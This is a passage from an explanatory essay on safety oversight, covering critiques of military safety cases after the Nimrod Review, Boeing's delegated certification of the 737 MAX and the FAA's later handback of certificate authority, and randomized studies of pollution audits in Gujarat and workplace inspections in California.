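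Critics have attacked both Haddon-Cave's choice of whom to blame and his starting date. According to a self-published web page, *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings*, he disregarded evidence that the ministry's airworthiness failings went back to the mid-1980s, blamed officers who had served since 1998 and praised some of their predecessors. The page also includes a complaint that the people he named had no right of reply. According to a companion page, *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, Baber should have inherited a safety case that the ministry had maintained continuously, but there was none, so he did more than the officers before him by commissioning one, however poorly his staff managed it.

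These pages are partisan, and Baber did have some chance to speak, since the Review draws on an interview with him. But their point about the missing safety case deserves weight. If earlier officers never commissioned a safety case, they left no bad document for an inquiry to criticise, and the blame falls on the person who finally did. A cautious officer might learn from this to produce as few records as possible. The criticism doesn't affect Haddon-Cave's account of what was wrong with the case itself.

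Haddon-Cave's account of the accident also conflicted with the coroner's. The coroner identified a different likely source of the fuel and recommended that the RAF ground the Nimrods until it had made certain repairs. Haddon-Cave thought the finding contradicted the evidence and the recommendation was based on a misunderstanding of the legal standard for risk. He also rejected the coroner's remark that the ministry had a "cavalier approach to safety", and blamed structure, culture and procedure instead.

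### Twelve shortcomings of military safety cases

Other military safety cases were poor too. Haddon-Cave listed twelve shortcomings of military safety cases in general, four of which arose because the writers did not know the equipment. Project teams routinely paid consultants who might never have visited the type of aircraft, and operators and maintainers contributed little or nothing. For older aircraft, consultants searched design documents from decades earlier, which he called archaeology, and described the aircraft as designed, ignoring the effects of age. The Nimrod case had several of these faults, even though its writers came from the manufacturer.

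The documents were also long and repetitive, sometimes because the consultant wanted to justify an invoice or give the report what Haddon-Cave called a "thud factor". They were written in obscure language, cost far more than the risks warranted, and gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. A busy reader may well miss the one hazard that could destroy the aircraft.

Writers also tended to start from the conclusion that the aircraft was safe and argue for it, when they should have been looking for whatever might make it unsafe, so the argument could hardly fail. Many wrote only to satisfy the regulations and followed the same mechanical format each time. In some consulting firms, secretaries had prepared the safety cases.

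Few people tested or used a finished safety case. Auditors looked at how a team had produced it rather than whether it was right. Lord Cullen, the judge who had led the Piper Alpha inquiry, heard the same complaint about the railways at his inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train collision in west London. Haddon-Cave quotes a former railway inspector, Major Holden, who told Cullen that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and did not check what was happening on the ground. Holden put this down partly to a lack of skill, and partly to a belief that an auditor need only confirm that a company was complying with its accepted safety case. Auditors seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

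Another witness at Ladbroke Grove, an assistant chief inspector of railways, said from personal experience that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective". Other executives told the inquiry they had been surprised by how valuable their employees' contributions were. Cullen had this evidence about consultants, paperwork and shallow audits by 2001, the year work on the Nimrod safety case began.

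The same faults can appear without a safety case. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, compares the Nimrod safety case with the written food-safety plan of a butcher whose meat caused an outbreak of illness. The plan contained false claims about quality awards and physically impossible cooling rates for meat, and it left out the bought-in products whose mishandling caused the outbreak. The inspectors who visited him did not notice these faults.

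### What Haddon-Cave recommended and what changed

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable" when people used them properly. He recommended that the regulator and the armed services write them in-house, with a major role for the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. Each aircraft type would have a single concise case, backed by a single risk register, throughout its service life. He summarised the qualities he wanted in the acronym SHAPED (succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite).

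He also proposed renaming them "Risk Cases", so that writers would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. This recommendation most directly addressed the habit of starting from the conclusion. All six SHAPED qualities concern who writes the document and how easy it is to use, so a team could write a short, clear, home-grown case that still only confirmed what everyone believed.

The government rejected the new name. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014), the government accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, 62 in full and 18 in principle. It also rejected a professional body for safety experts, a new title for one senior post, and a proposal that the new regulator decide when an aircraft could be released to service.

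His largest reform was an independent regulator for military aviation. The Ministry of Defence (2009) quoted a response calling for regulation and audit to be more independent of the people who deliver aircraft to operations day to day. The Military Aviation Authority began work on 1 April 2010. Atherton (2014) reports that it has about 250 staff under a three-star officer who answers to the Defence Secretary. But the service chiefs kept the decision to release aircraft into service. Blackburn, in *Ministers should always be ultimately accountable*, quotes the Defence Secretary telling Parliament that the new authority would "provide full assurance" but would not carry out the release itself. There are reasons to leave that decision with commanders who answer for their crews, but it means the regulator can find a safety case inadequate while someone else decides whether the aircraft enters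 service.

The name may have mattered less than the definition. Haddon-Cave wanted the Ministry of Defence to define a Risk Case as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP" ("as low as reasonably practicable"). The ministry's aviation manual and general safety guidance still describe a safety case as showing that a system is safe. But his wording might not have solved the problem either, since someone whose job is to confirm that risks are managed may not look very hard for evidence that they aren't.

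In Issue 3 of its manual, which cites documents from as late as 2018, the Military Aviation Authority explains why it commissioned research into safety cases. Its audits had found that how to develop and use a sound safety case was poorly defined and poorly understood, especially while the ministry was buying new aircraft. Too often, people with good intentions had produced a store of evidence with nothing to connect it to a claim about safety. The Authority compared these collections to the "warehouses" of impenetrable paper that Haddon-Cave had complained of. The research report is dated October 2016, ten years after the loss of XV230.

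On this evidence, the checking of safety cases had improved more than the writing. The auditors had looked at whether the arguments held together, as Major Holden had wanted railway auditors to do, and the Authority published their unflattering conclusion. It also rewrote its guidance, and the manual now contains questions for each stage of an aircraft's life, such as how someone other than the supplier will evaluate the supplier's data, and what the last independent review of the case found and how the team responded. QinetiQ could not have answered either question well in 2004. But a project team can learn to fill in answers without much thought, and we can't tell from the manual alone whether this has happened.

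### Are safety cases a good idea?

Some engineers think the fault lies in the method as well as in how people use it. *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2021) summarises the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's objection that safety cases can do harm even if cost is ignored. One reason is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Someone whose task is to argue that an aircraft is safe will collect reasons to think so, and has little incentive to check a helpful statement such as "this bay has fire suppression". The "safe anyway" assumption fits this objection well, and Habli and colleagues accept that the risk of confirmation bias is a credible criticism. They reject some other objections, such as the claim that engineers only ever write safety cases at the end of development.

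Tim Kelly of the University of York, who helped establish the modern form of the safety case in the 1990s, thought the method could work but often didn't. In a short 2008 article, a year before the Nimrod Review, he described seven traps, which Haddon-Cave and the Military Aviation Authority both summarise.

Kelly thought the biggest trap was to treat the document as the goal, instead of the convincing argument it should record. A related trap is the "apologetic" safety case, which engineers write after the design is fixed. By then an honest analysis might force an expensive redesign, so they assemble excuses from whatever evidence exists. Other safety cases gloss over awkward details, for example by citing a hazard log to claim that all identified hazards are under control, when the situation recorded in the log is more complicated. Some pile up detail as a matter of routine, and some are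 filed and never used again. Organisations also tend to train people to build the argument but neglect to teach them how to attack it.

The last of Kelly's traps is the lure of diagrams. Safety engineers often draw their arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, which starts with a claim at the top, such as "the system is safe", and branches down through smaller claims to the evidence for each. These diagrams can make gaps easier to see, but Kelly warned that large, colourful ones dazzle readers. Haddon-Cave had seen some that were yards long.

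Kelly's traps include most of what went wrong with the Nimrod. Defenders of safety cases can say that an expert had already identified the errors and a competent team would have avoided them. Leveson's supporters can reply that so many teams make these errors because the task itself leads people into them. Haddon-Cave took advice from Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid, and endorsed their view that a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled" and point out where more work is needed. That advice would help if it led the writer to list the risks that remained uncontrolled. But the Nimrod reports did list open hazards, and the project team closed them on paper.

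Supporters of safety cases often point to the North Sea, where operators of oil and gas platforms had to produce them after the Piper Alpha disaster. Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, argues that the operators own these cases, can tailor them to their own circumstances and can use the hazard analysis to change a platform while it is still being designed. He says the major accidents that used to recur there have stopped since the rules came in. But he is comparing one region before and after the rules, and the disaster changed a great deal besides the paperwork. Major accidents are also rare enough that a long period without one may be partly luck, and the people who wrote the Nimrod case should have kept this in mind when they considered the aircraft's thirty years of flying.

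Habli and colleagues, who also work at York, found very little research on whether safety cases are worth what they cost. The main study of their effectiveness relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners about their own experience. Reports of successful projects were little more than detailed anecdotes. The researchers add that the evidence for most safety activities is similarly thin, and that few safety cases are public, companies cannot easily share data, and nobody has funded studies with control groups. In their view, the useful question is whether a safety case regime does better than the alternatives, and under what conditions. Even a useless regime takes money and attention from other safety work.

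The main alternative to a safety case is a set of detailed rules for each kind of equipment. A rule against running a hot, badly insulated duct past fuel pipes in a bay without fire suppression would have prohibited the Nimrod's design, and an inspector could have applied it in an afternoon without judging an argument. But somebody has to foresee a danger before they can write a rule against it, and the Nimrod's danger came from changes that two companies made over twenty years. A safety case is supposed to catch such combinations. BAE Systems' analysts did catch part of this one when they listed the hot duct as hazard H73, but to assess it they needed someone to look inside the bay.

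## What happened when Boeing employees certified Boeing aircraft for the regulator?

The Nimrod's safety case failed partly because the people who wrote and approved it knew too little about the aircraft in service. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tries to avoid this problem through delegated certification, in which a manufacturer's own engineers, who know the aircraft in detail, make safety findings on the regulator's behalf. Boeing employees made many of those findings for the 737 MAX, which crashed twice in five months, killing 346 people. Some of these employees had asked about the weaknesses behind both crashes, but their questions never reached the FAA.

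Much of the evidence comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation. Its criticism of Boeing and the FAA is severe, but the staff worked largely from Boeing's internal emails and records. They also drew on the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a 2019 study by aviation authorities from several countries, and on audits by the Transportation Department's inspector general.

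### Who signs for what

An airliner needs two approvals before it can carry passengers. The type certificate covers the design. The manufacturer has to show that the design meets the regulations, and the FAA has to find that it does. Each finished aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it is safe to operate. An inspector checking a finished aircraft might notice a missing bolt, but would pass dangerous software if it were part of the approved design.

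Congress allows the FAA to delegate both kinds of work, and the agency has done so for more than 50 years. Until the 2000s it appointed individual engineers, some of them company employees and some independent consultants, and each had a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, which took full effect four years later. Under ODA, the FAA authorises a company, and an experienced company such as Boeing then appoints and manages its own "authorized representatives". Boeing's roughly 1,500 representatives acted for the FAA when they made a finding, but Boeing paid and supervised them, so they had the same conflict of interest as an auditor paid by the client.

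Boeing's managers and advisers also stood between the representatives and the FAA's technical staff, which spared the FAA many enquiries. But the multinational review found that representatives could contact the FAA's Boeing office only on technical matters, to understand a documented way of complying with a rule, and concluded that this prevented them from raising concerns freely. An engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that designees under the older system expected to lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that this check was gone.

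The multinational review counted 45 employees in the FAA's Boeing office in Seattle, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior. The inspector general counted 42 in 2020, including three inspectors and 23 engineers who did certification work as well as oversight. On either count, there were more than 60 representatives for every FAA engineer. Each Boeing aircraft programme had two FAA technical staff, some of them new engineers with little experience of airworthiness.

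With so few people, the FAA needed to keep the right work for itself. It meant to delegate designs that were well understood or low-risk and to stay directly involved in anything safety-critical or new. On the 737 MAX, it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. The work it first kept and then handed over included safety documents on the flight-control software that later caused the crashes.

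The inspector general had warned in 2015 that the FAA had no comprehensive way to decide how many staff it needed to oversee delegated work. He also found that its inspectors, lacking good guidance and data, often reported minor matters such as paperwork errors rather than problems that could lead to the loss of a critical system. In February 2017 three unions representing FAA staff objected to a plan to move engineers from reviewing designs before approval to auditing them afterward, because they thought the audits were unlikely to find unsafe features. The unions had an interest in keeping the review work for their members, but the inspector general had found the same weakness.

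### How MCAS got through certification

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. Its engines were larger than those on the previous 737 and mounted differently, which made the aircraft less stable in certain flight conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down without any command from the pilots by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a control surface at the tail. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS could push the nose down unnecessarily, and do so again after the pilots had corrected it.

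In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and he called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes pilots will respond to this condition within four seconds. Boeing engineers recorded the test in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorized representatives knew about it. The House committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, and Boeing said no rule required it to do so.

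By June 2013 Boeing staff were discussing how to describe MCAS. According to the notes of one meeting, emphasising it as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". The group decided to keep using the name inside the company but to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to the 737's existing speed trim system. An authorized representative agreed. When the committee asked about the meeting, a Boeing lawyer replied that the participants had agreed to keep the name MCAS, but did not mention the decision to describe it differently to outsiders.

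Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each 737 MAX if the FAA required pilots to train for it in a simulator. Southwest had 200 firm orders, so a simulator requirement would have cost Boeing at least $200 million on that contract alone.

In December 2015 an authorized representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. It was, and Boeing delivered the aircraft without fixing the vulnerability.

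In March 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful at low speeds to meet the FAA's requirements for how the aircraft behaves near a stall. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the change. He later told the committee's staff that he had not known at the time that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the test pilot had taken ten seconds to respond to it. Boeing did not redo its failure analysis for the redesigned system.

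Hours after the approval, Boeing asked the FAA to let it delete MCAS from the flight crew's operating manual. The FAA group in charge of pilot training agreed, without knowing that the system had just become stronger. Boeing did not tell the FAA's Boeing office about the redesign or update the certification plans. FAA test pilots knew because the change affected flight tests they took part in, but they did not tell the other offices. The training group and the Boeing office learned of it only after the first crash.

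During a test flight in June 2016, MCAS repeatedly worked against the pilot's attempts to trim the aircraft. A representative raised concerns about the repeated activations and about faulty sensor data, but Boeing colleagues, especially the test pilots, discounted them. The company concluded that there was "No real requirement violation", made minor adjustments, and did not inform the FAA.

The FAA approved the design in March 2017. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610, and the pilots counteracted it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off in much the same way.

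Unlike QinetiQ, which approved the Nimrod safety case without reading it, Boeing's representatives examined MCAS and asked about its reliance on one sensor and its repeated activation, the two features that brought down both aircraft. They resemble the careful guard in the warehouse example who writes "wedged open" on the log, except that Boeing kept the record and the regulator never saw it. What they reported depended on what they found, but it could change the outcome only if their Boeing colleagues agreed.

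Most of this may have been within the rules. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with FAA regulations, and the committee's staff accepted that not every nondisclosure they documented broke a rule. They concluded that the regulatory system was flawed if it could produce a compliant aircraft with these results. This is Bromley and Powell's gap between means and ends. An auditor who checked whether Boeing had submitted every required document might have reported no serious problem.

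In one case Boeing delivered aircraft that didn't match their own approved design. The 737 MAX was supposed to alert pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. In August 2017 Boeing learned that the alert did not work on most of the fleet because the software tied it to an optional display. A Boeing employee authorized to represent the FAA agreed to postpone the repair until 2020. By the time of the Lion Air crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft without a working alert and had not told the FAA or the airlines. The FAA's acting head later explained that safety regulations did not require the alert, but that once it was part of the approved design, every aircraft had to have a working one. When Boeing delivered these aircraft, it could still issue their airworthiness certificates itself.

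### Pressure on the people who checked

In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the committee. Of those who answered, 39 per cent perceived "undue pressure" and 29 per cent were concerned about what would happen to them if they reported it. People who felt under pressure may have been more likely to reply, or more afraid to. But these employees were supposed to act for the regulator, so it would be worrying if even a tenth of them felt this way. Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the 737 MAX programme, told the committee's staff that they knew about the survey but did not consider undue pressure a significant problem.

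The FAA had reason to know that some representatives favoured the company. By 2015 it was pursuing 13 enforcement investigations against Boeing, and it found that Boeing employees who should have represented the agency had represented Boeing instead. A settlement barred the top two officials in Boeing's ODA unit from advocating for the company. Boeing paid $12 million and risked another $24 million if it broke the terms. The Washington Post reported in 2019 that Boeing had missed some of its obligations and the FAA had not enforced the further penalties. The FAA could also remove an individual designee, but it rarely did. In one case under the older system, the FAA first had concerns about an engineer's work more than three years before it refused to renew his appointment.

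FAA specialists were also under pressure from their own managers. Federal rules require manufacturers to limit the damage that fragments can do if an engine bursts. In 1989 fragments from the tail engine of a DC-10 cut the hydraulic lines that moved its controls, and 112 people died when it crash-landed at Sioux City, Iowa. On the 737 MAX, similar fragments could damage the cable that controls the rudder. In 1997 the FAA told Boeing that fitting new engines to the 737 would require a review of this risk. In 2016 it offered Boeing a way to establish compliance without changing the design.

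At least six FAA specialists refused to agree to the proposed approach. Under its formal process for such disputes, the FAA set up a review board, which called in a panel of engineers and managers. In January 2017 the panel found that the approach fell short of the minimum level of safety, and the board endorsed its finding. The responsible manager replied that the agency had considered the recommendations but had followed all rules, orders and procedures in certifying the aircraft. According to the House committee, at least 18 FAA officials, 13 of them technical experts, had recommended against the approach.

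A regulator's managers need the power to overrule their specialists, because specialists can disagree with one another or ask for too much. The committee's staff accepted this but objected to the lack of a persuasive rebuttal. The specialists had asked whether engine fragments could cut the rudder cable, but the manager's reply dealt with whether the FAA had followed its procedures. Neither crash involved the rudder, so neither shows that the specialists were right.

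Later events supported a specialist's concern about another Boeing aircraft, the 787 Dreamliner. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer who had also sat on the rudder-cable board, testified that a colleague had proposed enclosing the plane's lithium batteries in a steel container to stop an uncontrolled fire. FAA managers did not support the idea and left the decision to Boeing's ODA unit, which approved the batteries without an enclosure. In January 2013, batteries on two 787s caught fire or gave off smoke. The FAA grounded the fleet, then required a steel container that vented outside the aircraft.

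Between October 2019 and February 2020, a contractor invited all 7,147 staff of the FAA's aviation safety organisation to take a survey, and 1,814 replied. In the service that certifies aircraft, 56 per cent of respondents thought outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions. Across the whole organisation, 43 per cent did not think the FAA delegated certification appropriately. But 69 per cent said they were comfortable reporting safety concerns, which suggests that the problem was less in raising concerns than in how managers responded to them.

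### The case for delegation

In January 2020 a special committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation to review certification after the crashes found the system sound and favoured improving delegation over abolishing it. Its main argument, which aviation regulators in many countries accept, was that the engineers who understand a new aircraft best work for the company that designs it, and that no government could hire enough people to match them. Even if the FAA did all the work itself, its staff would still have to ask the company how the aircraft behaved.

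The safety record also supports the case for delegation. Two months before the Lion Air crash, the FAA reported that deaths per 100 million passengers on US commercial flights had fallen by 95 per cent in twenty years. In 2019 its acting head cited one passenger death in ten years and 90 million flights. That is much stronger evidence than the thirty years of flying that reassured the Nimrod's managers. But most of those flights were on designs that were already well tested, so the record is little guide to how well the FAA catches a dangerous feature in a new one. Most of the years in which deaths fell also came before or soon after the ODA programme took full effect.

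It is also unclear how much of the blame belongs to delegation and how much to Boeing. The inspector general reported that four American manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018. The House staff investigated only Boeing's ODA unit, choosing their case because of a disaster, as Hopkins did with Longford. A comparison with the other manufacturers might show that their representatives report problems more freely, or that they also stay silent but have been luckier.

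The history of MCAS supports the special committee on one point, because the people who asked the right questions about the sensor were Boeing employees. The FAA's 24 engineers seem unlikely to have asked them sooner on their own. But that expertise only justifies using the company's engineers to find problems, not letting the company decide which of those problems the regulator hears about.

In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, made it illegal for company supervisors to interfere with them, and set up an expert panel to examine the safety culture of manufacturers with delegated authority. In February 2024, the panel reported a disconnect on safety between Boeing's senior management and the rest of the company. Boeing had reorganised the unit where these employees work, which made interference less likely, but the panel thought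 managers could still retaliate against them through decisions about their pay and the order of furloughs.

### The door plug

The expert panel was finishing its work when a door plug came off another 737 MAX on 5 January 2024, as the Alaska Airlines aircraft climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The plug is a door-sized panel that fills an opening some airlines use as an emergency exit. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found that four bolts that should have held the plug in place were missing.

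Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug so a contractor could repair nearby rivets, then closed it without refitting the bolts. Boeing's procedure required workers to record the removal of any part, but nobody recorded this one. A record would have prompted an inspection when the part went back. The Safety Board blamed Boeing for not giving its workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. It also faulted the FAA, whose surveillance and audits had not made Boeing correct repeated failures to follow the same procedure. In October 2024 the inspector general reported that the FAA's processes for finding and resolving Boeing's production problems were ineffective.

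The Alaska Airlines accident suggests that replacing Boeing employees with government staff is not enough. After the second crash in 2019, the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX and issued them all itself. In 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production faults. The Alaska Airlines aircraft was only a few months old, so the FAA must have issued its certificate. But a final inspection of the finished aircraft and its paperwork was a poor way to check bolts that were hidden behind a cabin wall and not mentioned in any record.

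Having the FAA issue the certificates for finished aircraft was also a poor remedy for MCAS. The software was part of the approved design, so an FAA inspector who examined each 737 MAX in 2018 would have had no reason to reject one because of it. The FAA made other changes after the crashes, but its longest-lasting sanction concerned the certification of finished aircraft, not the design approval that had failed.

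### Taking turns from September 2025

The FAA renewed Boeing's ODA in May 2025 for three years. From 29 September it let the company issue airworthiness certificates again for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, according to Le Journal de l'Aviation's *La FAA rend à Boeing l'autorité de certifier la navigabilité* (2026). Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternate weeks. In the announcement that ended this arrangement, the FAA (2026) said it had seen "comparable production quality findings" over eight months, whichever issued the certificates. On 20 July 2026 it returned all certificate issuance for both models to Boeing.

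Comparing Boeing's weeks with the FAA's was a better test than regulators usually carry out before they hand back authority. The same factories built the aircraft in both sets of weeks, under the same managers and with the same suppliers, so a large difference in findings would probably have come from the people doing the checking. If Boeing's staff had been approving aircraft without checking them properly, the FAA would have expected to record noticeably more faults in its own weeks.

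The test was probably informative about ordinary faults, although the announcement contains no counts. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that the FAA raised its limit on 737 MAX production from 38 aircraft a month to 47. At 47 a month, eight months of production would be 376 aircraft, or 188 for each side. As a rough calculation, if a competent inspector finds an average of two faults per aircraft, each arising independently, each side would record about 376 faults. Chance would seldom produce a gap of more than about 15 per cent between the two totals, so a serious habit of leniency would have shown up.

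The same numbers are far too small to show whether either side could find rare and dangerous faults. If one aircraft in a thousand left the production line with a fault as serious as the missing door bolts, the chance that none of the 376 had it would be more than two in three. Both sides would then have nothing to report.

Matching results also don't show how good the checks were. Boeing's staff may have matched the FAA's results because both found nearly everything, or because both relied on the same factory records and so missed the same things. The three organisations that passed the Nimrod safety case also agreed with one another. The FAA was issuing the certificates when the Alaska Airlines aircraft left the factory, so Boeing's staff could do as well as the FAA and still let through a plane with missing bolts.

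Boeing also knew which weeks it was issuing the certificates, and that the FAA would use the results to decide whether to restore Boeing's authority, so its representatives had good reason to be strict for eight months. Now that Boeing issues every certificate, there are no FAA weeks to compare with, and a lenient representative runs less risk. In 2016, representatives reported pressure from schedules and managers. That pressure would be more likely to return under a tight delivery deadline than during a trial the company wanted to pass.

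The FAA could have learned more by having its own inspectors re-examine a sample of the aircraft Boeing had already passed, without telling Boeing which ones. A second inspection of the same aircraft can reveal what Boeing's staff missed, while alternating weeks only allows a comparison of totals. The FAA could still re-examine aircraft this way. It has said it will continue to inspect and audit Boeing's production, including critical assembly work, and to monitor the company's safety culture.

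Bryan Bedford, the FAA's administrator, gave another reason for the decision: inspectors who no longer had to issue certificates could spend more time finding problems earlier in manufacturing. The door plug accident supports his argument, because an inspector on the factory floor could have seen that the bolts were missing before workers fitted the cabin wall over them. But the Safety Board found that the FAA's surveillance of the factory was already failing before the accident, so more inspection hours will help only if inspectors look at the work itself and make Boeing correct what they find.

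## Do audits and checklists work when tested against a comparison group?

The FAA's alternating weeks at Boeing were unusual because they made it possible to compare one checker with another. The Nimrod and Boeing findings otherwise come from accident inquiries, which, like those into Piper Alpha and Longford, leave out the accidents that checks prevented. If a thousand chemical plants would suffer twenty explosions in a decade without audits, and auditing them all prevented half, the remaining ten explosions would all happen at audited plants, most of which had probably passed. Someone who read all ten inquiry reports might well wrongly conclude that audits were worthless.

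To find out what a check achieves, researchers need to compare a group that gets it with a similar group that goes without it or gets a different version. The comparison is most convincing when researchers assign the groups at random, because the groups should then differ in little except the check. Few studies have tested audits and inspections this way, but those that have are informative.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

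In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered industrial plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, though the rules were otherwise strict on paper. An auditor had to visit in each of three seasons and measure pollution, audit teams needed relevant degrees and fresh certification every two years, and a plant that submitted no audit could lose its water and electricity.

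*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported. The regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, thought the reports were useless and gave them only a formal review. Industry had asked the court to scrap the audits because the Board did not follow them up.

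With the Board's cooperation, the researchers randomly assigned about half of the 473 plants subject to these audits in two industrial regions to a reformed system for two years. They allocated an auditor to each of these plants at random and paid every auditor the same fee, 45,000 rupees, from a central fund. They also arranged back-checks, in which engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. Auditors knew that the colleges would re-measure a fifth of their readings, but not which ones. In the second year, the fee rose to 52,500 rupees an audit for the most accurate half of the auditors and fell to 35,000 for the least accurate quarter.

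Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also back-checked some plants that had stayed under the old system. The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors had reported 93 per cent of these plants as within the limit, and had put 73 per cent in the narrow band between three-quarters of the limit and the limit.

Only 19 per cent of the back-checks fell just under the limit, where the auditors' readings clustered, and 59 per cent were over it. If plants had cleaned up just enough to comply, to save money, or if the authorities had set a limit that most plants could barely meet, the back-checks would have clustered there too. Some plants were also much cleaner than their auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors were making up readings, and suggested why they chose numbers just under the limit. Such a reading keeps the client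 out of trouble, looks less suspicious than a very low one, and costs less than taking a proper sample to prove that a clean plant is clean.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how likely a plant over the limit was to pass its audit, much as we asked earlier how likely a fire-door log was to be signed when the door was broken. If 59 plants in 100 were over the limit and auditors passed 93, they must have passed at least 52 of the 59, or 88 per cent, so a clean report gave the regulator almost no information. The estimate assumes the back-check was correct, although emissions vary from day to day and plants knew when the auditor was coming. A plant that cleaned up for the visit would have given a truthful low reading, but that would not explain why so many readings were just below the limit.

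Under the reformed system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, across all pollutants. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them, so neither better auditors nor better training can explain the difference. Some false reporting continued, since 39 per cent of the particle readings still fell in the suspicious band, compared with 14 per cent of the back-checks.

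Plants in the reformed system then reduced their pollution. Six months after the last audits, their average reading was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison plants' (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Capping a few extreme readings at the comparison plants reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, though Duflo and colleagues thought those readings were genuine.

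Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Many plants were so far over that a large improvement did not make them compliant. At plants that discharged without further treatment, one standard measure of organic waste in water averaged 191 milligrams per litre, against a limit of 30. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams, which is more than the limit but leaves the average plant far above it.

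The Board's penalties probably explain why only the dirtiest plants responded. The Board threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10 per cent of cases when its own inspectors found a reading less than one and a half times the limit, and in more than 70 per cent when the reading was above ten times the limit. An accurate report of a small violation was unlikely to bring a serious penalty, so the plant had little reason to act on it.

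The experiment tested the reforms as a package, so it can't show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depended on one another. An auditor who is paid more but not monitored can keep the extra money without doing better work, and one who faces back-checks but still needs the client's business has a reason to stay lenient. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee were too low to pay for sampling. Paying auditors for accuracy does seem to have mattered by itself, because reported pollution jumped when it began, though the researchers did not randomise that change. For the purely selfish auditor described earlier, the back-checks raised the risk of being caught from almost nothing to about one in five.

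About 30 per cent of the plants in each group submitted no audit in the first year, and the dirtiest plants may have been the least likely to submit one. The study lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges might eventually have begun colluding with the auditors. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced a benefit of about $7,300.

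### Random workplace inspections in California

Government inspectors avoid the Gujarat auditors' main conflict of interest, because employers neither choose nor pay them. Their inspections could still be perfunctory. Ordinary records make this hard to tell, because safety agencies send inspectors to workplaces that have had accidents or complaints. Those workplaces may look bad afterwards because they were already bad, or may improve because an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a better one. According to a trade article, *The evidence is in*, workers' compensation claims in Washington state fell by about 25 per cent among businesses cited for violations and by 5 per cent among those that had no contact with enforcement. Some of that gap could exist because cited businesses had just had an unusually bad year and would have improved anyway.

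California offered a better test because its safety agency chose some of its inspections at random from lists of high-hazard employers (Claims Journal, *Study*, 2012). *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces randomly inspected between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. All were single-location businesses in high-injury industries, such as woodworking and metalworking. The study compared how the two groups changed over the same period, according to a review by the U.S. Department of Labor (2014). This removes the effect of anything that affected both groups, such as a recession or a change in the law.

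In the four years after an inspection, inspected workplaces had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower workers' compensation costs than the comparison group. Levine (2012) told Congress that the team had found no effect on employment, wages, sales or credit ratings. This is evidence against the claim that inspections seriously harm employers, though a study of 818 businesses could have missed a small effect.

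After an inspection, employers might also become reluctant to report injuries, which would lower the injury count without making anyone safer. Under-reporting is unlikely to explain the whole result, because minor injuries would be the easiest to hide. If the cheapest 9.4 per cent of claims had disappeared, total costs would have fallen by less than 9.4 per cent, but they fell by 26 per cent. The cost estimate is probably less precise than the injury count, since a few serious injuries account for much of the money.

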